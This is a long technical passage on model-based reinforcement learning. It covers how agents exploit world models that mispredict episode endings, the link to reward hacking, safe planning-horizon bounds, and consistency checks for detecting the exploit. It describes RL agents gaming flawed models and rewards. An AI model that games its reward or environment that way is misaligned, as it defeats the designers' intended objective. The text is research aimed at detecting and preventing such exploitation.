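In Nav2d, the best choice is probably to combine two of these options. The terminal condition is simple and the observation contains the positions of the disc and the goal, so the designer can calculate from the predicted positions whether the disc is in the goal, and use the result to determine both the reward and whether the episode ends.

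For walking robots, a hand-written rule is a reasonable start if the model predicts heights and angles accurately near the limits. Otherwise, a learned predictor is safer when its probability is used as a weight than when it is compared with a cut-off, provided the probability is close to zero on ordinary steps. Any predictor will also have to handle faulty states produced by the model, which may be unlike anything in the recorded data.

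| Option | What the designer needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule on the predicted state | The exact terminal condition, and how to read its quantities from the model's state | A small, steady error near the limit keeps a finished episode going at full value |
| Learned predictor with a cut-off | Where endings occur, from enough recorded examples along the whole border, and a suitable cut-off | Any probability below the cut-off counts as no ending |
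| Learned predictor used as a weight | The same examples, and how often ordinary steps really end an episode | It undervalues endings it has rarely seen, and small false alarms shrink distant rewards |
| No ending, with a penalty or no reward after failure | How large a penalty makes failure unattractive, and whether the real environment can continue after it | The agent learns a different task and may find a way to live with failure |
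| One predicted event for reward and ending | That the goal reward comes only with an ending, and which endings count as success | A false event pays once for a goal the agent never reached, and survival rewards remain open to exploitation |

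## How far an agent can safely plan in a model with wrong endings

Each of these ways of handling endings can still leave an error, and how much that error can distort the agent's choices depends on how far ahead the agent plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for the longest planning horizon at which a model with a known error is safe. If the model completely misses even one ending, that horizon can be as short as two steps.

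### When a model reverses the order of two policies

A model can overestimate returns without doing any harm. If it doubled the return of every policy, the agent would still choose the best one. The paper therefore defines exploitation by how the model ranks policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π in the real environment and J′(π) for its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

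J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

The reward function is the same in both, and only the transitions differ.

This definition follows an earlier one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares two reward functions in a single environment. The pair is hackable if the same reversal occurs, where J is now the return under the true reward and J′ is the return under the stand-in that the agent optimises. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms, each really worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning both other rooms, even though its true return is lower. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

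A wrong ending can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose an agent can reach goal A, which gives a reward of 1/3, or goal B, which gives a reward of 1. Both end the episode. The model predicts B's ending correctly but assigns A's ending a probability of only 0.1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the formula for lingering values A at (1/3)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 3.06, which is higher than B's value of 1.

| | Go to A | Go to B |
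|---|---|---|
| Return in reality | 0.33 | 1 |
| Return in the model | 3.06 | 1 |

An agent trained in this model goes to A and loses two thirds of the reward it could have had. A smaller error would have been harmless. If the probability of A's ending in the model were 0.4, A's estimated value would be 0.82, more than twice its real value but still below B's.

### Why some reversal almost always exists

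The paper's main theorem is that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. It applies to any set of policies that contains a policy and all small variations of its action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless the policies' returns have the same order in the model as in reality, or are all equal in the model or in reality.

In the example with two goals, let q be the probability that the agent goes to A. Its return is 1 + 2.06q in the model and 1 − 0.67q in reality, so any increase in q raises the return in the model but lowers the real return.

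Most policies have many such probabilities, and the gradient of a return is the direction in which changing them raises that return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one return and lower the other. For example, if the return rises fastest to the north in the model and to the east in reality, a small step north-west improves the policy in the model and makes it worse in reality. The policies before and after that step are the pair the definition requires.

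In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero. The paper proves that the model then ranks all policies correctly. A return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to every policy.

Skalse and colleagues had proved the matching result for reward functions, but their proof relies on the return being linear in the reward. The return isn't linear in the ending probability, because that probability is in the denominator. Halving it therefore doesn't double the value of staying at a goal, as doubling the goal's reward would. The newer proof avoids this problem and covers both rewards and ending probabilities.

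The theorem still holds when restricted to policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, or to policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

However, the theorem doesn't give the size of the reversal or the chance that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee that hacking will happen. A behaviour that scores badly in training but would be excellent in reality also counts as a reversal, although an agent is unlikely to discover it.

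*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test for reward hacking, in which the trained policy must do worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. A similar test for model exploitation would depend on the policy the agent started with. An agent that used to choose between A and B at random earned 0.67 on average, so learning to go to A made it worse, but an agent that rarely reached either goal would have improved. The cube-pushing robot of Liu and colleagues would not count as exploitation under this test, because its real success rate rose even though it had learned a movement that the model predicted badly.

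The theorem also doesn't cover a designer who only has to choose among a few finished policies. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues show that almost any finite set of policies allows a stand-in reward that differs from the true one but never reverses their ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no equally general guarantee exists for models. But its counterexample is mild, because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly. One policy earns the reward at every step whatever the model predicts, another never earns it, and the third falls in between.

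Robotics researchers have measured how well world models rank policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), one world model ranked eight robot policies exactly as a conventional simulator did, while a second put several in the wrong order. The second model underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, which could lead a designer to pick the wrong one. *Compression Forcing* (2026) reports a world model that predicted more successes for the weaker of two versions of a robot policy, as judged by people watching the generated videos. Even a correct ranking is reassuring only for the policies tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits a flaw in the simulator.

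### Whether a missed ending is a specification problem

Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. In the example, an agent with a perfect model and a faulty reward that gives 3.06 for A and 1 for B would make the same mistake. The general proof builds a faulty reward from the two policies in the reversal. This reward is positive for states and actions that the worse policy visits more often in reality, and negative for those that the better policy visits more often.

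Some reward hacking can't be reproduced by an error about the next state. Suppose the designer wants the agent to press the left button, but the agent is rewarded for pressing the right one, and neither the intended reward nor the actual reward depends on the state. Pressing the right button is reward hacking, but no error about the next state could produce it, because the next state affects neither reward.

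Despite this asymmetry, a missed ending differs from a specification problem, in which the designer asked for the wrong thing. Nobody wrote the faulty reward in the proof, and one can construct it only after finding the two policies. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. An agent that hovers outside its goal in Nav2d fails even the literal objective, because the real task gives it only penalties.

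*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates specification problems from robustness problems by whether the reward the agent observes matches the designer's true measure of performance. In Nav2d the two match, so the missed ending is a robustness problem. The distinction matters for repair because a perfect model would stop the Nav2d agent from hovering but would not change what the button-pressing agent does.

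A faulty reward is harder to distinguish from a faulty model when robots are trained with a learned judge and generated video, because a false success can come from the judge (a faulty reward) or from the video (a faulty model).

### The safe horizon

Since some reversal is almost unavoidable, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε, in which a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. In the example, the gap is 2.06 in the model and 0.67 in reality, so the reversal counts at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 1.

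The model's error at a given state and action is the share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. Let δ be the largest such error over all states and actions. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), measures how far ahead the agent plans, and is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

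At a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon at tolerance 1 | Corresponding γ | Safe horizon at tolerance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 | 7.83 steps |
| 0.1 | 4.16 steps | 0.76 | 3 steps |
| 0.5 | 2.41 steps | 0.59 | 1.78 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps | 0.5 | 1.5 steps |

These horizons are much shorter than those in common use. With a tolerance of 1, δ would have to be about 0.0001 or less in every state at γ = 0.99, and about 0.000009 or less at Dreamer's γ of 0.997.

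The formula comes from a bound on how far a model can misjudge a single policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much of the probability the model and reality still share. Each step preserves at least 1 − δ of it, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. In the worst case, the policy earns 1 per step on everything else in one environment and nothing in the other, which gives a maximum error of

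B = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

Earlier proofs added a new error probability at every step, so the total could exceed 1. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the earlier bound is 99 and the new bound is 49.75, in a task where no return can exceed 100.

The last term in B is the value of lingering with a reward of 1 and an ending probability of δ. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is as tight as possible with an example that amounts to a wrong ending, so no other transition error of the same size can distort a policy's return more. In the example, one environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other also gives 1 per step, but each step has a probability δ of leading to a state that gives no reward and has no exit.

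A reversal involves the returns of two policies, and the model's estimate of either or both may be wrong. A reversal of more than ε on both sides requires the two errors to add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible if each is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives H. In the first row of the table, a state that gives a reward of 1 per step without ending has a return of 11, and the same state with a 1% chance of ending at each step has a return of 10, so the difference exactly equals the tolerance.

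In the example that proves the safe horizon is tight, an agent can stay in a rewarding state by taking either of two actions. One is safe, and the other ends the episode with probability δ. The model swaps the two, so an agent that plans with it chooses the dangerous action.

### One missed ending sets the limit

Because δ is the model's largest error anywhere, more accurate predictions in other places don't lengthen the safe horizon. In the example with two goals, the model puts 90% of the probability on the wrong next state at A, so δ is 0.9 even if every other prediction is perfect. At a tolerance of 0.5, the formula allows a horizon of 1.54 steps.

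The limit H is very cautious. The model starts to rank A above B only when the horizon exceeds 3.86 steps, and a reversal larger than 0.5 needs more than 7.36 steps. The paper's examples show a similar gap. At γ = 0.9, two exploitable pairs of models had reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula could rule out only reversals above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. A horizon longer than H is therefore not evidence that the agent will exploit the model.

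Average error can give a more precise answer for a particular policy. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version of the bound that averages the error over the states a policy visits in reality. A policy that goes to B never visits A, so the model predicts its return correctly. For a policy that goes to A, Jiang's exact formula gives an error of 2.72, which is the whole difference between 3.06 and 0.33. But training favours policies that visit states where the model is wrong, so a low average over recorded data is reassuring only if the data include those states.

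Average prediction error can also be a poor guide for reasons unrelated to episode endings. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model in the TwoRoom task and found that the version least accurate at predicting a single step was by far the best for long-range planning. The paper suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions.

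The theorem behind the safe horizon also assumes a finite number of states and actions, but positions in Nav2d are continuous. A model that predicts one exact next position therefore has a δ of 1 whenever it is off by any amount, because it puts all the probability on the wrong state. Jiang shows that small errors in position still do little harm if the value changes smoothly with position. That condition fails at the edge of a goal, because a tiny step across it ends the episode.

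The theorem also assumes that the model's rewards are correct, so it doesn't cover the stray rewards that the Nav2d model may predict outside the goal, or a judge that reports a false success. Lobel and Parr's bound on a single policy allows for wrong rewards, so one could derive a safe horizon that accounts for them, but it would be shorter. In practice, the formula is more useful for showing how quickly the danger grows with the horizon than for choosing γ.

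### What a shorter horizon costs

Lowering γ makes a missed ending less valuable to the agent, but it also reduces the value of real distant rewards. Suppose the model is perfect, but B is five steps further away than A. At γ = 0.76, the safe value for a model error of 0.1, the five extra steps reduce the value of B's reward from 1 to 0.25, so the agent again goes to A by mistake, this time because it is short-sighted. At γ = 0.99, B would remain the better choice even if it were 109 steps further away than A.

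*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) bounds the loss with one term for each side of this trade-off. The first term is the largest possible reward multiplied by the difference between the true effective horizon and the one used for planning. An agent that cuts its horizon from 100 steps to 11 could therefore lose up to 89 times the largest reward. The second term covers errors in the model, and it grows with the planning horizon and shrinks as the model gets more data.

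They tested this on small, randomly generated tasks with ten states and two actions. As the planning γ rose towards its true value of 0.99, real performance first improved and then got worse. The best γ was higher when the model had more data. But the errors in these tasks came from having few samples everywhere, whereas a missed ending can be a large error in one place. More data would justify a longer horizon in Nav2d only if the extra data corrected the model's error at the goal's edge, as it apparently did for the single-level model.

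Varying γ from state to state can reduce this drawback. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) suggests this because a task may need a long horizon only for a few states. With wrong endings, the designer would do the reverse, keeping γ high in most states and lowering it near those where the model is unreliable. Lowering γ there has the same effect on later rewards as raising the predicted ending probability.

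An agent can also look far ahead by using longer time steps, like those of the upper-level model in Nav2d. This helps only if the model's error per long step is no larger than its error per short step, and the agent exploited the upper-level model most.

### Why short imagined rollouts leave the horizon long

If a critic estimates the value of what comes after an imagined rollout, the agent still plans over the full effective horizon set by γ, even when the designer keeps rollouts short to limit the damage from wrong endings.

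Suppose that each rollout at A lasts one step and that the critic initially values A at 0. The first update gives A a value of 1/3. The second adds that estimate, reduced by the discount and the predicted ending probability, to another reward of 1/3. If each update replaces the old estimate completely, the value of A after n updates is

3.06 × (1 − 0.891ⁿ)

Shorter rollouts delay the error but don't prevent it. With them, A looks better than B after four updates and reaches 90% of its false value after 20. With 15-step rollouts, A reaches 97% after two updates.

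*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) describes a related way for errors to spread. If a model predicts a state that the agent can never reach in reality, real experience never corrects that state's value, yet the critic uses it to update the values of real states. An example is a state in which the agent has reached its goal but the episode continues. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still treats such false values as a difficulty for long-horizon planning.

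Short rollouts can create errors of their own. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset. When they replaced the learned model with the true one, existing methods failed completely in most environments. Each rollout started from a recorded state and stopped after a few steps, so the agent could reach some states only on the last step. The critic used its value estimates for those states as targets but was never trained on the states themselves, and the agent learned to seek out the ones the critic overestimated most. Rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10, but the critic's values would have required rewards of around 100 million. A high predicted value can therefore come from the critic alone, without any wrong ending.

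*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that longer rollouts can reduce this overestimation. The target for a rollout of H steps is the sum of its predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate multiplied by γᴴ, so a longer rollout relies less on the critic. Their agent stops a rollout when 100 copies of the model disagree too much, and many of its rollouts last 64 to 512 steps. On simulated walking robots, its average score was 80.1 with the loosest limit on disagreement and 22.5 with the strictest, which kept rollouts short.

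Ni and colleagues' argument depends on the predicted rewards being more accurate than the critic. When the model misses an ending, the rewards it predicts past that point are false, and a 15-step rollout can already contain most of the false value. Ni and colleagues also give their agent the true terminal condition, so it never relies on a learned ending predictor. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, their agent averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best other model-based method. They attribute this to narrow data, difficult contacts with the ground and walls, and sparse rewards.

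Other results on rollout length also conflict. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which trains a driving agent, some imagined data helped a great deal, but longer rollouts raised the predicted values and led to overestimation. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that robot policies improved with longer rollouts over the range it tested. It suggests that a longer rollout is more likely to reach a success, the only event that gives the robot a reward. A short rollout that starts far from the goal may contain no reward, so the agent has to rely on the critic for any sign of progress.

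## Detecting the exploit through trajectories the real environment could not produce

No planning horizon or rollout length guarantees that an agent won't exploit a wrong episode ending, so the designer has to check whether it does. One way is to look for imagined rollouts that could not happen in the real task, such as a rollout with two goal rewards in a task where reaching the goal ends the episode.

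A full check has five steps.

1. Write consistency rules, which are statements that hold for every real trajectory of the task.
2. Test the rules on recorded real episodes.
3. Compute the violation rate, the share of imagined rollouts that break a rule, on the rollouts the agent trains on.
4. Start again from the same states with recorded actions, and compare the two rates.
5. Run the agent's actions in the real environment, and compare the return and the ending time with the model's predictions.

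In Nav2d, Schiewer and colleagues did versions of steps 3 and 4 when they counted rollouts with several positive rewards and replayed recorded actions.

### Writing rules and testing them on real episodes

The rules come from the task's description or code. The rules below suit a task like modified Nav2d, except the last, which suits games and robot videos.

| Rule | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
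| The task pays the goal reward at most once | A missed ending, or reward outside the goal |
| A step that pays the goal reward also ends the episode | Reward and ending borders that have separated |
| Nothing counts after an ending | A training target that still includes later rewards |
| No step is longer than the maximum displacement | A jump into the goal or past an obstacle |
| Objects do not vanish | A danger that disappears |

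The "at most once" rule needs a rollout long enough to contain a second reward. The rule that links reward and ending needs only the step on which the agent arrives, so it also works on very short rollouts. The displacement rule gets weaker as the model's steps get longer. A disc in Nav2d can move about three diameters in one real step, but about 24 in one upper-level step. That limit may be too loose to catch much.

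If a real episode breaks a rule, either the rule is wrong or the recording is. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a model of Pong in which the ball teleports back into play after a score. A rule that the ball must move continuously would catch this, but real episodes would also break that rule in some versions of Pong, which serve a new ball from the middle of the screen after each point. Recording errors can also cause false alarms, for example if the software joins the end of one episode to the start of the next.

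Passing this test doesn't prove a rule. If 300 real episodes contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty matters most for rules that the designer guessed from watching the task.

### Counting the violations that matter

The violation rate should come from the agent's own training rollouts, with the same starting states, length and random variation in the actions, because separate test rollouts may never visit the places where the agent collects false reward. Recording the rate throughout training also makes sense, because it can change a lot, as it did for the single-level agent in Nav2d.

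Reward predictions are never exact, so a rule about rewards needs a threshold. An ordinary step in modified Nav2d gives a reward of −0.01. Suppose the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. About 31% of ordinary steps will then have a positive predicted reward, and 97% of 15-step rollouts will contain at least two such steps. Counting every positive reward would therefore make a fairly accurate model seem very inaccurate.

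A threshold of half the goal reward removes this noise but misses some real exploits. An agent that collects 0.3 per step at the border never reaches the threshold, yet it gains by lingering wherever the predicted ending probability is below about 29%. A better threshold is based on the model's errors on real steps that pay no goal reward. If the errors in the example follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.064 would flag only one ordinary step in 10,000. An agent could still collect smaller rewards unnoticed, but it would gain by lingering only where the predicted ending probability is below about 5%.

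A violation can be well above the noise and still not benefit the agent. Suppose the model's estimate of the goal's edge is uncertain, so that one step before arrival it predicts half the goal reward of 1 and an ending probability of 0.5. An agent that goes straight in collects 0.5 at the edge and 1 on the next step, which breaks the "at most once" rule. But the training target multiplies the second reward by 0.5, the probability that the episode has not already ended, so the two rewards add up to the correct total of 1 before discounting.

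To separate such cases from real exploits, one can weight the rewards as the training target does. Let xₖ be the predicted goal reward at step k as a fraction of the real one, after adding back any step penalty, and let dₖ be the predicted ending probability. The number of goal rewards that the rollout effectively pays is

N = x₀ + (1 − d₀)x₁ + (1 − d₀)(1 − d₁)x₂ + …

In the real task, N is never above 1. The formula leaves out the discount factor so that a delay can't hide a repeated reward.

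| Imagined rollout of 15 steps | Steps with positive reward | N |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the goal with ending probability 1, followed by stray full rewards | 15 | 1 |
| Passes through the blurred edge and enters the goal | 2 | 1 |
| Stays at the blurred edge throughout | 15 | 1.00 |
| Stays where the reward is 1 and the ending probability is 0.1 | 15 | 7.94 |

All four rollouts break the "at most once" rule, but only the last one gives the agent more reward than the real task would. The blurred edge is harmless because the reward is as uncertain as the ending.

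N also needs a threshold. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, but a constant error of 0.02 per step adds up to 0.3 over 15 steps in which the model predicts no ending.

### The same starts with recorded actions

A high violation rate could come from a model that is wrong near the goal whatever the agent does. To test whether the agent's choices affect the rate, the designer can run a second set of rollouts from the same states, with the same warm-up, and give the model recorded actions in place of the agent's.

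In an example with invented figures, 180 rollouts from 1,000 starting states break a rule when they use the agent's actions, compared with 12 from the same states when they use recorded actions.

| Actions | Rollouts | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Recorded | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |

The difference is 16.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 19. This gap is too large to be chance, and the model and the starts are the same, so it must come from the actions. The 12 violations show that the model also sometimes makes the error on realistic action sequences. The interval covers only variation between rollouts of one trained agent, so another training run might give a quite different rate.

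The comparison can still be misleading because a recorded action sequence stops when the agent reaches the goal and the real episode ends. If the model misses that ending, the control rollout has no actions left to collect a second reward, so even a model that missed every ending could pass the "at most once" rule. The designer can avoid this by checking that every goal reward comes with an ending, or by extending both sets of rollouts with the same kind of filler actions. The plots of Schiewer and colleagues don't have this problem because they show the reward and the ending at each step.

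The two sets of rollouts may also differ in how often they reach the goal. If 600 of the agent's rollouts and 300 of the recorded ones collected at least one goal reward, the violation rates among those would be 30% and 4%. The ratio between the rates would fall from 15 to 7.5, which is still large.

The difference may also arise because the model is poor at predicting any actions that differ from the recorded ones, rather than because training taught the agent to seek out the error. A third set of rollouts, with actions from an untrained agent, helps to separate these explanations. If it gave 170 violations, the unfamiliar actions alone would explain nearly the whole gap. If it gave 30, training has probably led the agent to the error. N helps here too, since an agent that has learned the exploit should collect more from each violation.

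Similar rates in both sets can also mislead, because a model that largely ignores the actions will make the same mistakes with any of them. Hansen and Wang check for this by shuffling the actions between examples and measuring how much the prediction error grows. If it grows by less than 10%, they treat the model as ignoring the actions.

### Trying the actions in the real environment

A broken rule shows that something in the rollout is wrong, but it doesn't identify the faulty prediction. Suppose the model predicts the full goal reward at steps 6, 7 and 8 without ending the episode. To find the error, the designer can put the real environment in the same starting state, replay the same actions and see what happens.

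| Real outcome | Error in the model |
|---|---|
| The agent receives the reward at step 6 and the episode ends | It missed the ending |
| The agent never receives the reward | It predicted reward outside the goal |
| The agent receives the reward at step 8 and the episode ends | It predicted the reward two steps too early |

In all three cases the model overstates the return, but correcting the ending predictor would fully solve only the first.

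Exact replay needs a simulator that the designer can reset to a chosen state. Near a border, a small error in the predicted position can decide whether the agent gets in, so a single replay is weak evidence. With a physical robot, the designer can let the policy act from similar starts and compare averages. The upper-level agent in Nav2d is harder to test, because a gap between prediction and outcome may come from the lower level rather than the model.

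*Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a method that plans inside a learned model, and compares predicted and actual returns over ten episodes for each of three training runs. The task is Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright. The differences were quite small, which the paper takes as a sign that the policy may not exploit the model. It suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step helped. The result is weak evidence about endings, because swinging the pendulum upright does not end the episode.

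Two errors can also cancel out and leave the returns similar. A missed ending might add reward in some rollouts while a false ending removes it in others. Comparing the ending times as well would reveal both errors.

### Distance from familiar states

Rewards in Reacher and HalfCheetah change at every step with distance, speed and effort, so Schiewer and colleagues had no single goal reward to count and could not easily repeat their Nav2d tests. Instead, they checked whether the agent's actions led the model into unusual states.

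For each of their four environments, they built a library of familiar model states from real episodes, some played with random actions and some with the agent's. The model received the real observations at every step, which kept these states close to reality. They then generated imagined rollouts from the same warm-up steps, using either recorded actions or the agent's own, and measured the Euclidean distance from each imagined state to the nearest one in the library.

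| Environment | Single-level model | Upper-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Nav2d | Similar distances for both kinds of action | Agent's actions lead further away |
| Pointmaze | Similar distances | No such pattern |
| Reacher | Similar distances | Agent's actions lead further away |
| HalfCheetah | Agent's actions lead further away | Agent's actions lead further away |

Schiewer and colleagues report in the main text that the upper-level agent's actions led to notably uncommon states in all four environments, but they exclude Pointmaze in the figure caption. They suggest that the ball's momentum in Pointmaze smooths out small differences between action sequences. They also suspect mild exploitation in the single-level HalfCheetah model, because HalfCheetah is their hardest environment and has the most action dimensions.

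Schiewer and colleagues call unusual states a prerequisite for model exploitation, not proof of it. An agent may reach a new state that the model predicts well. But exploitation may not require unusual states. A state with the disc just outside the goal is very close to states that appear in nearly every successful episode, and a small error in where the model places the boundary for ending the episode is enough for an exploit.

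The distances are also hard to interpret. Schiewer and colleagues suspected, when choosing how to compare goals, that similar situations do not always lie close together in this kind of model's state space, so a large distance may mean that the model has encoded a familiar situation differently. The test is best used to decide where to look more closely.

### Learned scores for plausible transitions

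Another option is to learn from real data what a plausible step looks like. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Consistent Dynamics Models are Strongly Generalizable for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called MOREC, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They train a discriminator to tell recorded transitions (a state, an action and the next state) from generated ones, while a second model learns to generate transitions that fool it. The average output D of the discriminators from different stages of training, which lies between 0 and 1, gives the "dynamics reward":

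r_D = −log(1 − D)

A transition with D = 0.9 scores 2.3, and one with D = 0.1 scores about 0.1. The agent never receives this score as a reward. During an imagined rollout, several models predict next states, and MOREC picks one at random, strongly favouring high scores. If the chosen transition scores below a set minimum, the rollout stops.

On rollouts from a simulated walking robot, the score correlated at −0.761 with the model's actual error, so transitions with higher scores were usually more accurate. In a small refrigerator temperature-control task, a policy trained with the filter had a return of −78, compared with −640 without it and −270 for the policy that collected the data. MOREC beat earlier methods on 18 of 21 robot tasks. Its average score was 4.6% above the previous best on one benchmark and 25.9% above on a harder one.

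These results make MOREC a promising general check, but they don't show that it can detect a missed ending. The discriminator's only inputs are the state, the action and the next state. If an agent stays at the edge of its goal, the predicted next position may be plausible, and the error is in the ending flag, which isn't an input. Luo and colleagues also ran their test of long rollouts on HalfCheetah because it has no terminal state.

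A designer could add the reward and the ending flag to the discriminator's input. The discriminator might then learn that a goal reward without an ending never occurs in real data. After a missed ending, however, the next transition starts inside the goal, where there are no real data. The generated transitions used in training also start from recorded states, so the discriminator's score inside the goal would be an extrapolation.

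*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) also scores steps by comparing them with real transitions. Its network estimates how far a predicted state would have to move to become a plausible successor of the current one. The network gave a randomly chosen inaccurate prediction a higher score than an accurate one 80% of the time in a navigation task called Wall and 69% of the time in PointMaze. Guessing would give 50%.

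They distinguish states that no action could reach from states that some action could reach, but not the one taken. Their detector looks for the first kind, so it misses errors that lead to another valid state. A missed ending will often be such an error, because an agent still standing beside its goal is in a valid state. A separate detector, which inferred the action from the states before and after it and compared it with the action actually taken, did no better than guessing.

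### Scores based on agreement

Some methods look for signs of uncertainty within the model, so they need no rules or record of correct answers. Hansen and Wang tested three such signals on about 9,000 video sequences from 200 tasks. One measures how much the predicted next state varies when the model generates it several times. All three correlated with rollout quality at a magnitude of about 0.80, and errors were concentrated where training data was sparse.

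The signals also rise with movement in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by a measure of motion, usually an average over the whole task. An agent that hovers beside its goal may move less than one that crosses the room, and its rollouts may then look more reliable than they are. Comparing these rollouts with recorded steps at a similar speed would be fairer.

Agreement can also be misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. *IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) shows this in a task where a puck hits an object at several speeds. Each imagined result implies a certain mass and friction, and a consistent model should imply the same object at every speed. One test model ignored the object and always predicted a typical slide. Its predictions disagreed by only 0.006, close to the 0.005 for a model with the true physics.

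Mehta and Baviskar then required each set of predictions to also fit two real pushes of the same object. The faulty model's disagreement rose to 0.165, which separated it perfectly from the correct model. They found the same weakness in a learned video model that was given real pushes of either the right object or a different one. Its predictions agreed with each other better for the right object in only 52% of cases. When the predictions also had to fit the real pushes, the score was better for the right object in 73% of cases.

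The same could happen with episode endings. If several copies of a model learn from the same data, and that data contains no endings in a strip beside the goal, they may all fail to predict the ending there and agree completely. Their agreement is useful evidence only if some real episodes reach that strip.

### Rules for video and rules found automatically

In video models, the designer usually can't read positions or endings directly. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades each physical rule from 0 (satisfied) to 1 (severely broken) by inspecting the generated video, without a real video for comparison. For example, objects must persist, move coherently and respond to contact. The overall score is formally defined as 1 minus the average violation. With five rules, a rollout that completely breaks one and satisfies the rest still scores 0.8, so reporting each rule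 separately is safer.

A video can follow these rules and still show the wrong outcome. Yang and colleagues gave models actions that should make the robot fail, such as releasing an object too early, and checked whether the video still showed success. The model Happy Horse scored 92 out of 100 for keeping objects consistent but only 56.4 for showing failure when the actions should cause it. A robot that earns reward for apparent success could exploit this without breaking any physical rule.

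Oh and Yun (2026), in *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, found a related problem when they filtered robot videos with an anomaly score based on geometry and motion. The robot's average success rate was 66.2% in unfiltered videos, 74.6% in the least anomalous ones and 79.0% in reality. The filter seems to have improved the average, but estimates for individual tasks still had large errors in both directions. For stacking cups, filtering raised the estimate from 63% to 79%, further from the real rate of 45%. Over the five tasks, the average distance from the real rate fell only from 20 to 18 percentage points, and each real rate comes from ten attempts.

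In one task, lifting an eggplant, the filtered estimate fell from 74% to 64%, further from the real 75%. Oh and Yun explain that a robot that never touches the object causes no visual distortion, so its video gets a good score. They conclude that physical consistency is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

Researchers can sometimes discover a rule from the model instead of writing it themselves. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) searched the internal states of Dreamer models trained on videos of a frictionless pendulum for a quantity that stayed nearly constant. Bao found a quantity resembling energy in every one of these models, and it drifted during imagined rollouts. Bao found nothing comparable for pendulums with friction. This kind of search would not directly find a rule about endings, because an ending is a sudden change.

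A designer who doesn't know the correct outcome may still know how a change in the situation should affect it. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes What-If World, a benchmark with 319 pairs of situations that tests whether changing the cause moves the generated outcome in the expected direction. For a navigation task, a designer could move the goal slightly further away and check that the model predicts a later ending.

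### What consistency tests miss

Some imagined rollouts are possible individually but far too common. In Doom, a few seconds can pass without a fireball, but a model in which the monsters never fire is clearly wrong. Comparing how often such stretches occur in real and imagined play can reveal the error. With invented figures, 50 of 1,000 short stretches of real play might contain no fireball, compared with 900 of 1,000 imagined ones. The real stretches should come from the same agent in similar situations, because a change in how the agent plays can also change what happens in the real game.

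False early endings usually break no rule either, because a rollout that stops too soon looks like a short episode. In Nav2d, the designer could add a rule that an episode ends only in the goal or at the time limit. Such a rule is harder to write for survival games, where a player can die in many ways. The designer can compare how often episodes end in the model and in the real environment, or let the agent continue in the real environment past the point where the model predicted an ending.

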